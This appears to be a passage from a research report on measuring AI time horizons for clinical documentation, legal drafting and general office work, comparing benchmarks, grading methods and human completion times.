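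Control groups matter because doctors' times change for reasons other than the scribe. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis* describes a group of 3,442 doctors in which time on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit among those who used a scribe and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes among those who didn't. Doctors' own impressions are even less reliable. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most doctors reported saving hours a week outside clinic hours, but the logs of frequent users showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes.

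Time saved is not a time horizon, because it combines the quality of the drafts with the time doctors take to check them. Suppose a note takes t minutes to write, checking a draft takes c minutes, and a share S of drafts is good enough to use. If the doctor rewrites the rest from scratch, the average saving is

S × t − c

A doctor would save an average of half a minute on a five-minute note if half the drafts were usable and checking each one took two minutes. The saving would be the same if 90% were usable and checking took four minutes. With a success curve of slope b = 1, the 50% horizon is 5 minutes in the first case and 45 minutes in the second. To distinguish these cases, a trial would have to record how many drafts doctors accepted for notes of different lengths.

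### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests medical conversations rather than documents. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) reports that it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria that doctors wrote for them. Each conversation has its own rubric. A later version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 tasks from clinicians' conversations with AI, and 190 doctors contributed to it.

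OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the answers in the original version. It agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. In tests with models from September 2024, doctors could improve the AI's answers by editing them. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored doctors.

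The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores for HealthBench Professional:

| Answers from | Score |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 43.7 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

OpenAI created the benchmark and sells the product with the highest score, so independent results would be more convincing. Because the doctors had unlimited time and internet access, their score shows how well they did on the rubrics but doesn't measure how long the work takes.

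GPT-5.4 scored only 1.9 points more than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. On Liu and colleagues' tasks, the success rate rose from 28% with GPT-5.4 to 46% with GPT-5.5, released a month later. The two medical benchmarks suggest very different rates of progress, and neither expresses its scores in human completion time, so we can't tell which is closer to the trend in software.

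### From acceptance rates to a horizon

Placing the documents on a human-time axis shows what is missing:

| Work | Human time | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatient visit note | About 5 minutes | Not reported in the scribe trials |
| Discharge summary | Not measured by Mehri and colleagues | 85.3% trusted by both raters |
| Specialist advice with orders and a note | Not reported by Liu and colleagues | 46% with GPT-5.5 |

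No row has both numbers. To see how much the missing time matters, suppose that a discharge summary takes 20 minutes. This figure is invented. The 50% horizon then depends on the slope of the success curve and on whose trust counts:

| A summary passes if | Share that passes | Horizon if b = 1 | Horizon if b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters trust it | 85.3% | 1.9 hours | 6.2 hours |
| A randomly chosen rater trusts it | 91.1% | 3.4 hours | 16 hours |
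| At least one rater trusts it | 96.9% | 10.5 hours | 104 hours |

The same ratings of the same summaries give horizons from under two hours to over a hundred hours. If the summaries took 40 minutes to write rather than 20, every horizon would double. The estimates are unstable because nearly all the summaries passed, which puts the 50% point far beyond any document in the study.

The tasks with a 46% success rate are much more promising, because a model that passes almost half of its tasks has a horizon close to their length, whatever the slope b. If all the tasks took a specialist one hour, GPT-5.5's horizon would be 52 minutes with b = 1 and 47 minutes with b = 0.6. Timing doctors on these tasks would be a good first step towards a medical time horizon, although that horizon would cover placing orders as well as writing.

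Researchers would still need to show that longer tasks are harder, because none of these studies compares success with human completion time. Mehri and colleagues report results by department, and Liu and colleagues report them by specialty and type of task. Most models did worst at planning treatment, which is complex and open-ended. But GPT-5.5 did best at working out which tests a patient needs and how serious the risks are, tasks that Liu and colleagues also describe as long. If doctors' times predicted success only very weakly, METR would exclude this benchmark from its main analysis under the rule it applies to others.

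Raters would also need the patients' records to find omissions and invented details. The human times would have to come from doctors who work without AI and don't already know the patient.

### Rare severe errors

Even a well-measured 50% or 80% horizon would leave out the errors that matter most in medicine. In the chart review study, one AI summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when it was recorded as "moderate". This error could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

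Average quality is a poor guide to safety. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* cites NOHARM, a study of clinical recommendations by 31 language models. The recommendations had the potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and models' safety was only moderately correlated with their scores on existing benchmarks. NOHARM tested advice rather than clinical notes, so its harm rate doesn't apply to notes, but it is plausible that average quality is a similarly poor guide to the safety of notes.

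Even very rare errors matter because there are so many documents. Afshar and Baumann report that their health system has created 208,447 notes with its scribe. If 1% of the drafts contained a severe error and doctors caught nine out of ten, about 200 notes would still be dangerously wrong. Omissions are especially easy to miss in review because nothing in the draft points to them.

A 99.9% horizon would suit clinical documents better, but METR's tasks can't support even a 99% horizon. With b = 0.6, the formula converts a 50% horizon of 12 hours into a 99.9% horizon of 0.4 seconds.

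Measuring the rate of severe errors directly takes very large samples. If a study finds none in n documents, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3/n. Finding none in 292 summaries would rule out only rates above about 1%, and ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 documents.

Doctors make severe errors too, so a hospital might reasonably accept an AI that makes them no more often than doctors do. But comparing the two requires even more data. If doctors made a severe error in 0.1% of documents and an AI in 0.2%, a study would need roughly 23,500 documents from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

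A 50% horizon could still indicate which documents are worth drafting with AI if a doctor checks each draft. Hospitals would need to know the rate of severe errors for a type of document before sending any drafts of that type unread.

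## What can be measured in legal drafting?

Nobody appears to have published a time horizon for legal drafting. Law has better data for estimating one than medicine does, because a legal benchmark gives both a success rate and an estimated human completion time for the same tasks. But few of those tasks involve drafting a document, and the benchmark closest to real drafting has no measured human times.

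### How long legal documents take

A lawyer may take a few minutes to reword a clause, several hours to write a research memo, and days or weeks to draft a long contract or court brief. This range suits a time horizon better than the few minutes that most visit notes take, but the available figures come from three sources that cover little of it.

For Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* (February 2025), lawyers reported how long they took to answer questions about documents. For *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), experts estimated a time for each task in a benchmark by the company Mercor. *Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, 2026) used rough times for three levels of complexity in a benchmark by Harvey, which sells AI to law firms.

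| Work | Human time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting, explaining or summarising text | 39 minutes | Reported by the lawyers in Vals AI's study |
| Corporate law tasks | 2.4 hours | Estimated by experts for Vidgen and colleagues |
| Screening a matter | 3 hours | Estimated by Geng and Liu |
| Due diligence | 10 hours | Estimated by Geng and Liu |
| A complex matter | 20 hours | Estimated by Geng and Liu |

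None of these is a measured time for a clause revision, a research memo, a contract or a brief. Vals AI's lawyers did revise clauses, but the 39-minute average covers only the three tasks that every AI vendor in the study attempted. In a second study, Vals AI's October 2025 *VLAIR* report on legal research, lawyers also timed themselves on 200 questions. Both groups worked from the same instructions as the AI products, so their times are those of lawyers new to the matter and the client.

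Vidgen and colleagues checked some of their time estimates by having experts who had not written the tasks do 96 of them, drawn from law, banking and consulting. The experts took an average of 1.37 hours. The average estimate for those tasks was 1.70 hours, which is 24% too high. The paper gives a figure of 33% because it compares the measured time with the average estimate for the whole benchmark. If the law estimates are too high by the same 24%, the average law task takes about 1.9 hours instead of the estimated 2.4.

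### Citations, deadlines and negotiating positions

A program can check much of a legal document. In a contract, it can confirm that every defined term has a definition and that each cross-reference leads to the right clause. In a brief, it can look up each citation in a database of cases and compare the quotations with the originals. These checks catch serious errors. By October 2025, Vals AI had counted over 370 reported instances of practitioners using AI to prepare court submissions containing invented citations or incorrect legal analysis.

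Finding a case in a database with a program does not establish that the case supports the argument. Similarly, software can count 30 days from a given date, but someone first has to decide which event started the deadline period.

Lawyers can reasonably disagree about the rest. Suppose a supplier wants to limit how much it would owe a customer if its product failed. One lawyer might propose a very low limit and expect to negotiate, while another might propose a moderate one because the supplier needs the deal quickly. The better choice depends on the client and the other side. Similarly, two good lawyers might lead a brief with different arguments because they disagree about what will persuade the judge.

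Lawyers agree more often when they mark specific criteria. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), two attorneys gave the same verdict on 83.4% of criteria, a kappa of 0.644. In *JudgmentBench*, where lawyers chose the better of two answers, agreement was 66%, though the tasks were different. Agreement on criteria is higher partly because the rubric settles disputed questions in advance. If a rubric requires the memo to rate a risk as "high", lawyers can agree on whether it does so even if some of them would have rated the risk as moderate.

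### AI products compared with lawyers

In Vals AI's first study, law firms supplied questions and model answers, and a language model graded the responses. The lawyers used for comparison did not know they were in a study. The task closest to drafting was redlining, which means proposing or reviewing changes to a contract. On the 20 redlining questions, the lawyers met 79.7% of the criteria and the product Vincent AI met 53.6%. The report gives two figures for Harvey's product, 65.0% in the table of results and 59.4% in the text.

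The AI products did well when the question included the clauses as plain text, but worse when a contract needed several careful changes. In those cases, they often just inserted the standard wording.

On summaries, by contrast, all four AI products outscored the lawyers, with scores between 58.9% and 77.2% compared with the lawyers' 50.3%. Vals AI found that the lawyers tended to write very short answers, which sometimes omitted details in the rubric. Their reported times therefore don't show how long it would take to write answers that meet every criterion. METR would exclude unsuccessful attempts from a task's human completion time, and many of these attempts would be unsuccessful under a strict pass mark.

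The study also contains a little evidence about document length. Among ten tasks that involved building a chronology from a document, the two most difficult had the lowest average scores, and the three with the longest documents were all in the bottom four. But the tasks with the shortest documents did not have the highest scores. Ten tasks is a very small sample, and page count is only loosely related to how long a lawyer needs.

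For the research study, at least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing who had written it. Accuracy counted for half of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%. The four AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers scored 69%. Scores were 14 points lower on average for questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction. This may be due to the length of those questions or the difficulty of reconciling different laws.

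Vendors could withdraw from both studies before publication. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part in the research study and then withheld its results. The published scores may therefore overstate how well legal AI products performed in general. They also cover only products from 2025 or earlier.

### Benchmarks with criteria written by lawyers

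*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Scale AI, includes 500 legal questions. Lawyers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each question and weighted them from −10 to 10, with negative weights for harmful or irrelevant content. In November 2025, the best model scored 0.50 out of 1 on all the questions and 0.37 on the hardest half. The researchers chose that half by how badly AI models scored, and they don't report how long the questions take a lawyer, so the scores can't show whether models succeed less often on questions that take a lawyer longer.

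APEX-Agents has 160 corporate law tasks set in 12 simulated projects. An AI agent must search a project's files, about 161 on average, and use applications such as email and a document editor. The law tasks have an average of 4.57 criteria each, and the agent must meet all of a task's criteria. In January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best on the law tasks, completing 25.9% of them.

This is enough to estimate a very rough time horizon. If every task took the average of 2.4 hours, the model's 50% horizon would be 50 minutes with a slope of b = 1 and 25 minutes with b = 0.6. With the corrected average of 1.9 hours, the horizons would be 40 and 20 minutes, respectively.

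These figures provide little evidence about drafting, because only 20 of the 160 tasks require a file and the rest require a message. They are probably also too low, because the experts could test tasks on leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and revise them to be harder. Many of the tasks may therefore be hard for reasons unrelated to length. Legal Support Network's *Introducing BigLaw bench* describes a set of research problems that Harvey similarly selected because leading models could not solve them.

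The averages for the three professions in APEX-Agents do not show success falling as human time rises. Consulting tasks have a shorter estimated time (1.69 hours) than law tasks, but the best score on them was lower (22.7%). A better test would compare law tasks with each other. Vidgen and colleagues released the expected time for each task with the rest of the data, so other researchers could fit a success curve to all 160 law tasks.

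Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark is the closest to real drafting. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes about 1,250 tasks based on matters that practising lawyers had handled. Each task gives the agent a short instruction, like one from a partner to a junior lawyer, and requires a finished document. Harvey sells products for this kind of work, but others have run the benchmark independently. On 19 November 2026, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon first on a private set of 120 tasks. The model met 96.30% of the criteria but completed only 27.08% of the tasks.

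### One contract task marked in two ways

One of Harvey's tasks shows how the same work can receive such different scores. A company is about to buy a fictional software firm for $458 million, and some of the firm's contracts let the other party end or change the agreement if the firm is sold. The agent must find these provisions among eight major contracts and other files, then write a memo on the risks. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues.

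Suppose an AI system writes five memos, with these invented results:

| Memo | Criteria met | What is missing | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | Nothing | Yes |
| 2 | 56 | One dollar amount | No |
| 3 | 56 | One deadline | No |
| 4 | 55 | Two recommendations | No |
| 5 | 51 | One legal issue, worth six criteria | No |

The memos meet 96.5% of the criteria on average, but only 20% are complete. If a lawyer needs ten hours for the task and b = 1, a 20% success rate gives a 50% horizon of 2.5 hours. Someone who mistook the average score for a success rate would get 275 hours.

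Grupen and colleagues require work to meet every criterion because a missing issue could change the terms of the deal or cause trouble after it closes. This is a good reason to reject memo 5. A supervising lawyer could correct memo 2 in minutes, but only after noticing the error. PRBench's weights already separate essential criteria from less important ones, so a memo could pass by meeting all the essential ones.

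Requiring a memo to meet every criterion also makes the result very sensitive to grading errors. If the attorneys' disagreements in *Legal Research Bench* came from independent mistakes, equally likely in either direction, each attorney would misjudge about 9% of criteria, and a perfect memo would pass all 57 only 0.4% of the time. The model grader in APEX-Agents was more accurate, rejecting 1.9% of the criteria that experts had marked as met. At that rate, a perfect memo would pass about a third of the time. Real errors tend to cluster on a few ambiguous criteria, so the true pass rates are probably higher.

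Errors in the rubric have the same effect. Before the November results, Harvey removed 17 criteria from the private set of 120 tasks. No answer could have met any of them, so each had made its task impossible to complete.

Geng and Liu point out that the benchmark has no controlled trial with lawyers, so nobody knows how often lawyers would pass. If they completed only 30% of the tasks under the same rules, the best AI system would be almost level with them. A timed trial would provide both the lawyers' pass rate and the missing human times. One attempt at each of 30 tasks, ten from each of Geng and Liu's three levels of complexity, would take 330 hours and cost about $115,000 at the $349 an hour they use for lawyers' time.

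### How fast scores are rising

If the tasks stay the same, their human completion time is not needed to estimate a doubling time. For tasks of equal length, the horizon is that length multiplied by the odds of success raised to the power 1/b. Dividing a later horizon by an earlier one cancels the length:

h₂/h₁ = (odds₂/odds₁)^(1/b)

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, give the best success rates on two legal benchmarks at different dates. The formula turns them into doubling times:

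| Benchmark | Best success rate | Doubling time if b = 1 | Doubling time if b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | About 7% in May 2026, 25% in October | 2.3 months | 1.4 months |
| *Legal Research Bench* | 48% in July 2026, 55% in October | 7.4 months | 4.4 months |

The doubling time of about three months for competition mathematics lies within this range, but the range is too wide for the match to mean much. Each estimate uses scores from two dates a few months apart. The May score for Harvey's benchmark comes from its first release and the October score from Vals AI, so part of the rise may come from differences in the test. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported a best result of 14.2% in July, but with its own software and a different grader. The slope b also comes from software work, and finding its value for legal work would still require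 human completion times.

On some legal work, AI models still succeed too rarely for their capability to be estimated in human completion time. On LegalReasonBench, a benchmark from micro1, where Zhang and colleagues work, the best model scored 51% on weighted criteria, but no model met all the criteria for any matter.

### Trials with law students

Randomised studies of legal work have mostly measured how much AI helps a person. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2023) randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The students with AI worked much faster, but graders who did not know who had used it found only slight and inconsistent improvements in quality. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) compared students using OpenAI's o1-preview, Vincent AI or no AI. Both tools raised productivity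 on most of the six tasks, but o1-preview led to some invented material in the students' work.

Students in these studies could correct the AI's mistakes, ignore a bad draft or ask for another. As with the AI scribe trials, the results therefore do not show how often the AI would have completed a task alone.

The results from students who worked without AI may be more useful for estimating a time horizon. Researchers timed these students on fixed legal tasks and graded their work blind, and most legal benchmarks lack such data. If an AI system did the same tasks alone and the same graders marked its work, each task would have both a human time and an AI success rate. Practising lawyers would probably be faster than the students, though.

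### Clauses that fail years later

A contract can look sound for years until the parties disagree about what a clause means. Grading contracts by what eventually happens to them would be closer to what clients care about than any rubric, but the results would arrive too late to measure current AI. If a clause reaches court after three years and horizons double every four months, the best models by then will have a horizon about 500 times that of the model that wrote the clause.

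Most contracts never reach court. If one in 100 led to a lawsuit, 1,000 AI-drafted contracts would produce only about ten lawsuits, and those contracts would not be typical, since people are more likely to sue when a lot of money is at stake. Whether a clause causes trouble also depends on things other than the quality of its drafting, such as whether the business relationship goes well or the law changes.

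A court may dismiss a complaint, the document that begins a lawsuit, within months, which is sooner than some other outcomes arrive. Zhang and colleagues mention evidence that courts dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often. The drafting may be worse, or the cases may be weaker, since people who can't find a lawyer willing to take a weak case may be more likely to use AI. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare complaints based on the same facts.

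For many purposes, expert review is a reasonable substitute for testing a contract in court. Law firms already rely on it when they send out a contract once a senior lawyer approves it. A time horizon based on that approval would show which contracts AI can draft well enough to satisfy a reviewer.

Reviewers' approval would not show that AI-drafted contracts hold up as well in court as approved human-drafted ones. Reviewers have learned to look for the mistakes that lawyers make, and AI may make different ones.

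Researchers could test reviewers on contracts that courts have already ruled on. They would mix clauses that failed with similar ones that held up, and ask lawyers who did not know the cases to identify the failures. If the lawyers did little better than chance, their approval would be weak evidence that a new clause will work. The test would be less reliable for model graders, whose training data may include the judgments.

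## Does success fall with task length across office work?

Four large studies cover many occupations and record how long the work takes a person. In three of them, AI succeeds less often on longer tasks, though the one with the most human ratings found only a slight decline. In the fourth, whose projects take people the longest, success does not fall with length. When success depends so little on length, a change of three percentage points in the success rate can change a 50% time horizon several-fold.

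### Short written answers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the MIT research group FutureTech, is the study with the most human ratings. It started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks that make up each occupation. GPT-4 selected the tasks on which a language model could save a worker at least 10% of their time, and GPT-5 turned them into scenarios of about 150 words each. The study covers 12,078 scenarios based on 6,648 tasks.

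Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation confirmed that a scenario was realistic and estimated how long it would take. They also rated answers from five AI models on a scale from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A 7, the pass mark, meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. An 8 meant that the answer was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant that it was better. Across 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 50% scored at least 8 and 27% scored 9.

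By the workers' estimates, the median task took 2.75 hours and some took more than a week. The success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long, which corresponds to a slope b of about 0.12 on the success curve. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's software data, they got a slope equivalent to 0.47, about four times as steep.

For the best models of mid-2024, the fitted success rate fell from 67% on six-minute tasks to 44% on five-day tasks. If success fell with task length as steeply as METR found, a model that passed 67% of six-minute tasks would pass only about 7% of five-day ones.

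Mertens and colleagues describe two ways AI could progress. If success falls steeply with task length, each new model suddenly succeeds at a narrow range of longer tasks that earlier models nearly always failed, like a crashing wave. If the decline is shallow, success rises gradually at every length, like a rising tide. Their data fit the second description, since models released in 2025 outperformed earlier ones by about the same amount at all lengths. On tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continued, models would pass 88% to 97% of such text-based tasks by 2030, which the researchers regard as an upper bound.

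The study also gives separate results for medicine and law, where the benchmarks and trials had not compared success with human time. This table converts some of its slopes to b:

| Job family | Answers that pass | Slope b | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.18 |
| Management | 56.0% | 0.12 | 0.07 to 0.17 |
| Business and finance | 55.6% | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
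| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Legal | 49.8% | −0.03 | −0.20 to 0.14 |

Success has no clear relationship with task length in medicine or law. The estimate for law comes from only 600 ratings, but even the top of its confidence interval is far below METR's slope.

The curve for computer occupations is nearly as flat, although METR found a steep one for software. The difference must come partly from how the two studies set and mark their tasks. Each scenario contains all the facts the model needs, and answers are limited to 700 words. A manager might estimate two days for a budget review, mostly for collecting figures from five departments. If the scenario supplies those figures, the model skips the longest part of the job. The workers' estimates probably include some work that the model skips,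 but the study did not time anyone to check.

Errors in the time estimates also flatten the curve, because they mix short tasks with long ones. Mertens and colleagues simulated this and found that the median error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to flatten METR's slope to match theirs. That is implausibly large, since 80% of the expert estimates for METR's tasks fall within a factor of four.

Their simulation left out grading errors, which have a similar effect. If workers accepted 20% of bad answers and rejected 20% of good ones, the slope near a 50% success rate would shrink by 40%. METR's slope would fall from 0.47 to 0.28, still more than twice the slope in the MIT study. The two kinds of error together could explain a good part of the gap, but some of it is probably real.

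### Finished work from 44 occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* has 1,320 tasks that require finished work such as spreadsheets, slides and reports. They cover 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied the instructions and a finished example for each. They also reported how long each task takes, and other experts in the occupation checked these times.

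OpenAI used 220 of the tasks for its main results. The median task takes five hours and the longest takes 100. Experts from the same occupation compared the AI's work with the human's without being told which was which, and spent over an hour on average on each comparison. They may sometimes have guessed, since xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

In the first results, from 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best. The judges rated 47.6% of its work as good as the expert's or better. The win rate of OpenAI's own models had risen from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, put more weight on this trend than on the scores themselves, partly because the judges agreed with each other in only 71% of comparisons.

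Models' win rates against experts were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. The share of tasks the models completed successfully may have fallen even faster.

### Long freelance projects

The 240 projects in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) are much longer. The researchers bought most of them from freelancers who had already completed them for clients. Each project includes the client's instructions, any input files and the professional's finished work. The freelancers reported taking a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours per project. Many of the projects involve design, architecture, animation, video or audio.

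Three people compared each AI submission with the professional's work. To pass, a submission had to be at least as good as the professional's and acceptable to a reasonable client. Submissions from Manus, the best AI agent when the index launched in October 2025, passed on 2.5% of the projects.

The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of submissions would agree 95% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well judges agree on work close to the pass mark. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI produces better work.

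Scores have since risen quickly. In Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the organisation that developed the index with Scale AI gives these pass rates:

| Model | Projects that pass |
|---|---|
| Manus, the best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The last three models also had better tools than the earlier ones, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second AI agent that criticised their drafts, so part of the improvement comes from the new set-up. Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5.1 in November 2026 (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the best current model would probably score higher than 15.8%.

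When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by human completion time, AI success was flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. It concluded that time horizons do not suit this benchmark. Some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, are still too hard for AI, while models can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

The small number of successes is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Fable 5 passed about 38 projects, and project lengths vary enough that we can estimate the slope b to within about 0.26. If the best estimate is close to zero, a slope of 0.6, as for recent models on METR's tasks, is very unlikely.

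However, longer projects could still be harder within each type of work. Suppose a model has these success rates:

| | 5-hour projects | 20-hour projects |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 10% | 5% |
| Coding | 40% | 25% |
| All projects | 16% | 21% |

Success falls with project length in both audio and coding work. But if 80% of the five-hour projects are audio and 80% of the 20-hour projects are coding, the overall success rate rises with length. The index has about ten projects for each of its 23 categories, which is too few to test for this effect. The MIT study had enough data to compare tasks within occupations, and doing so made its curve even flatter.

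### Conversations with Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index studies work that people bring to its model Claude. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the January 2026 edition draws on a million conversations and a million transcripts from software that uses Claude, all from November 2025. Claude analysed the transcripts, estimated how long each task would take a person without AI, and judged whether the task had succeeded. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate falls as the estimated human time increases, in the same direction as METR's results.

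These success rates are probably higher than Claude would achieve on a random sample of work, because people choose which tasks to give it. They learn which tasks it does badly and stop assigning them, and they are likely to be more selective when a failure would waste a whole day.

Suppose Claude succeeds at 70% of one-hour tasks, 60% of the easier half of eight-hour tasks, and 10% of the harder half. Its true success rate on eight-hour tasks is then 35%. If users bring nine of the easier eight-hour tasks for every harder one, the observed rate is 55%. A success curve through the true rates gives a 50% horizon of 3.3 hours, while one through the observed rates gives 15 hours.

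Users can also help by splitting a long job into short requests, correcting mistakes at each step and supplying missing context. When they do, Claude's success on an eight-hour task may be the success of Claude and a user working together.

Claude may also misjudge whether a task succeeded. If a user thanks it for a contract and a lawyer rejects the contract the next day, Claude sees only the thanks. It may also miss its own mistakes for the same reason it made them. If these mistakes are harder to spot in longer work, success will seem to fall less steeply with task length than it does. But Claude might also judge a task to be long because the conversation went badly, which would make the decline look steeper than it is. Experts could check both the time estimates and the success judgments on a sample of tasks from users who agreed to share their work.

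### Why the results disagree

The four studies differ in almost every part of the measurement:

| | Mertens and colleagues | *GDPval* | Mazeika and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 12,078 written scenarios | 220 tasks, many with files | 240 freelance projects | 2 million transcripts |
| Median human time | 2.75 hours | 5 hours | 11.5 hours | – |
| Source of times | Workers' estimates | Experts' reports, checked by others | Freelancers' reports | Claude's estimates |
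| Judge | Workers in the occupation | Experts in the occupation, blind | Trained evaluators and experts | Claude |
| Pass mark | Usable without edits | As good as the expert's work | As good as the freelancer's work | Task judged successful |
| Best result in 2025 | About 70% on 1.5-hour tasks | 47.6% | 2.5% at launch | – |
| Success on longer tasks | Slightly lower | Steadily lower | Flat or slightly higher | Lower |

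Task length can't explain the large differences in success. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and passed 1.7% of the freelance projects. The median freelance project is 2.3 times as long as the median GDPval task. With a slope of b = 0.6, that difference in length would lower the success rate only from 39% to about 28%.

Task selection explains some of the remaining difference. The MIT study kept only tasks that GPT-4 classified as ones a language model could help with, while much of the freelance work requires skill with images, sound or three-dimensional models. All three benchmarks also leave out much of what makes office work difficult. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, Epoch AI, 2026) notes that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and fairly self-contained. When OpenAI shortened GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original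 length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

The level of success depends heavily on the pass mark. OpenAI asked other experts to review the work on which GPT-5 had lost. They rated about 29% of it as bad or catastrophic and the rest as at least acceptable, including 23% that they preferred to the human's. If acceptable work counted as a success, GPT-5's success rate would rise from 39% to about 82%. The newest models still fail stricter standards. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for its employees.

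But the pass mark seems to have little effect on the slope. When Mertens and colleagues raised the pass mark from 7 to 9, the success rate fell by more than half, while the slope b changed only from 0.12 to 0.09. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have similar pass marks, yet they differ in both the success rate and how it varies with task length.

File formats probably account for much of the gap between those two. The tasks in the MIT study needed only text. On GDPval, GPT-5 did best on plain text and Claude on spreadsheets, slides and PDFs. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares until OpenAI instructed it to check its files, and the full set of instructions raised its win rate by five percentage points. The freelance projects require videos, animations and building designs. In the 2025 results, 17.6% of the AI submissions had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete,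 such as an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

Such failures can hide the effect of length. Suppose a model can work out how to complete 90% of five-hour projects and 75% of 50-hour projects, but can produce the right files for only one in five of those. It would pass 18% of the shorter projects and 15% of the longer ones, a difference too small to detect with 240 projects. As models get better at producing files, success on this benchmark could begin to fall with project length.

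The choice between human and automated judges matters most when models improve. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on four earlier AI systems. The automated judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as human judges did, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice as many. One of GPT-5.5's submissions included an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator. The submission's 3D model was crude and had no surface textures, but a judge would have to open it to find out. The automated judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order.

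Human judges may also miss more in long work. Evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on each freelance project, while GDPval's experts took nearly two hours on their first comparison for a task. Mazeika and colleagues reduced this risk by auditing every submission that the judges had passed. The workers in the MIT study read only short answers, but nobody checked their ratings against a second worker's. If they often rated bad answers too high and good answers too low, the study's curve of success against task length would be too flat.

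### Why a flat curve makes the 50% horizon unstable

Raising a nearly flat success curve slightly moves the point where it crosses 50% a long way. Suppose all tasks take a person three hours. The formula h = t × (odds of success)^(1/b) gives these 50% horizons:

| Success on three-hour tasks | Horizon if b = 0.6 | Horizon if b = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 4.8 hours | 31 hours |
| 60% | 5.9 hours | 88 hours |
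| 63% | 7.3 hours | 253 hours |

Three extra percentage points add less than an hour and a half to the horizon with the steeper curve, but almost triple it with the slope from the MIT study.

Chance alone can change a result by nearly this much. The MIT study averages about 1,500 ratings per model, so the 95% confidence interval for a success rate of 60% extends at least 2.5 points in either direction. That is enough to multiply or divide the horizon by 2.4, even if the slope b is known exactly. The slope is also uncertain. Controlling for occupation reduced it from about 0.12 to 0.07, which would raise the horizon in the middle row from 88 hours to more than 700.

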